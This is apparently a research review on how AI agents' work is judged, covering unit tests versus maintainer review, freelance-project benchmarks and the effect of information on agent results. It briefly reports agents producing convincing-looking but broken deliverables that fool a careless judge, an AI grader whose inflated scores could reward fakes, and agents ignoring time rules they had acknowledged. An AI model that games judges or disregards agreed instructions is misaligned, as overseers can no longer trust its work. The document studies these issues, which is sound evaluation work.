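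AI systems can also succeed when people judge their answers. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. In its second round, expert referees graded ordinary written proofs from four AI systems in a double-blind review that also considered novelty and clarity. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. As in the study of research papers, the questions were unpublished and experts judged the answers, but each question was definite. The test may also have been easier, because the problems had short proofs and only one of the four systems had to succeed on each.

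### The same code before two judges

The same software can be judged by running tests or by reviewing it by hand. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared the two methods on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found that the projects could not have used any of them without changes.

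The four submissions that passed were still unfinished. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on the whole task, so the agent had done useful work.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study. Four people who maintain such projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. Because reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, METR also gave them changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the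 models' changes that passed the automatic tests.

The tests checked only whether the code worked, while the maintainers also wanted it to be clear, follow the project's conventions and leave other code intact. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of meeting these other standards. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, could not respond to comments. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. If so, missing information is part of the explanation. But the projects in the first study were well documented, so the agent could have found most of their conventions itself.

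The newest model in the larger study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR found weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than on the tests. When it counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference in the rate of improvement shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

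METR also measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. The 18 software tasks took people 1.3 hours on average, so its 38% pass rate is roughly what one would expect from that horizon. But in this sample, the model produced no code that a project could use without changes. A time horizon therefore depends on how people judge success as well as on how long the task is.

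The measure is also harder to apply to the strongest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. An outside critique, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, calls for tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days. Longer tasks would extend the scale but could still be narrow.

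### Freelance projects

Outside programming, the length of a paid task seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

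| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also found that success rates were no lower on projects that take people longer. Agents can finish some work, such as digital art, in minutes when it would take a person hours, but they still fail at jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

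The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months supports the view that broad training and scale will close the gap. However, the newer models also had better software, a second agent that criticised their work, and budgets of $50 or $150 per project instead of $30, so the rise does not measure improvement in the models alone.

One of the architectural projects shows how an agent can satisfy a careless judge. The client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted an accurate floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but anyone who opened its 3D model could see that it was malformed and had no surface detail.

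The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that inspected the files. The judge matched the human evaluators on the earlier models used to calibrate it, but it scored newer models much higher than they did. It put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the human figure, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, more than twice the human figure. Judging this work requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer choose between them. But using it as a reward in training might teach a model to make more convincing fakes.

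These projects are less open-ended than they may appear. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained. The benchmark excludes work that involves talking to the client or waiting to see how things turn out. Of the failures analysed at launch, 46% involved poor quality and 36% involved incomplete work, with some involving both. An agent that delivers half a video, for example, has failed at a task with a clear goal. The low scores are therefore good evidence that agents could not yet do most of this work, but only weak evidence that a lack of structure was the reason.

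### Changing what the solver knows

Chen and colleagues directly tested whether giving agents information about methods improves their results on the same task. In 30 runs, the agents started with a method proposed by an experienced human researcher, which they had to try faithfully before changing or replacing it. In another 30 runs on the same faults, the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

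This is evidence against the first view only for tasks with a good score. Both groups of agents had a survey of the literature, so one more idea added little to what they already knew. They could also find out within an hour whether an idea worked.

Taking information away seemed to matter more. In runs on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7% when the agents had no literature survey, and from 23.3% to 17.1% when they could not read one another's results. Losing internet access made no detectable difference. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once and call the results suggestive. Even that may overstate the evidence, because the two starting figures, 29.4% and 23.3%, differ by about as much as the effect attributed to sharing results.

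Adamczewski and Bloom report another negative result in mathematics. On a related set of open conjectures, neither a more elaborate agent nor a large library of mathematical papers improved accuracy over a basic agent with few tools. They still provided both, in case later models could use them better.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, outlines of successful reasoning did help the strongest models. This may be because those models had no running score to show them that they had started badly, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents could test one method after another. If so, advice helps most where feedback is scarce, and the first two views partly describe the same shortage.

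But a system must also follow the advice. In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents explored too little before committing to an idea, so they told the agents in the main study to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. The agent in the persona project planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents acknowledged rules about how to divide their time, then ignored them as the work went on. They had been given a reasonable research strategy but could not keep to it over several days.

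These studies show little about whether a system notices that it lacks information and asks for it. Chen and colleagues' agents had a full briefing, and METR chose software tasks that needed no private knowledge. Researchers could test this more directly with the same software tasks by giving some agents the full description, others a version with important details removed, and a third group the shorter version and a maintainer who answers questions. The gap between the first two groups would show how much the missing details lower performance, and the third group's results would show how much of that loss an agent can recover by asking.

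Some newer tests at least require a model to gather context for itself. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch AI staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held it to the standards they expect of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later test of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. None of them met the standard for an employee.
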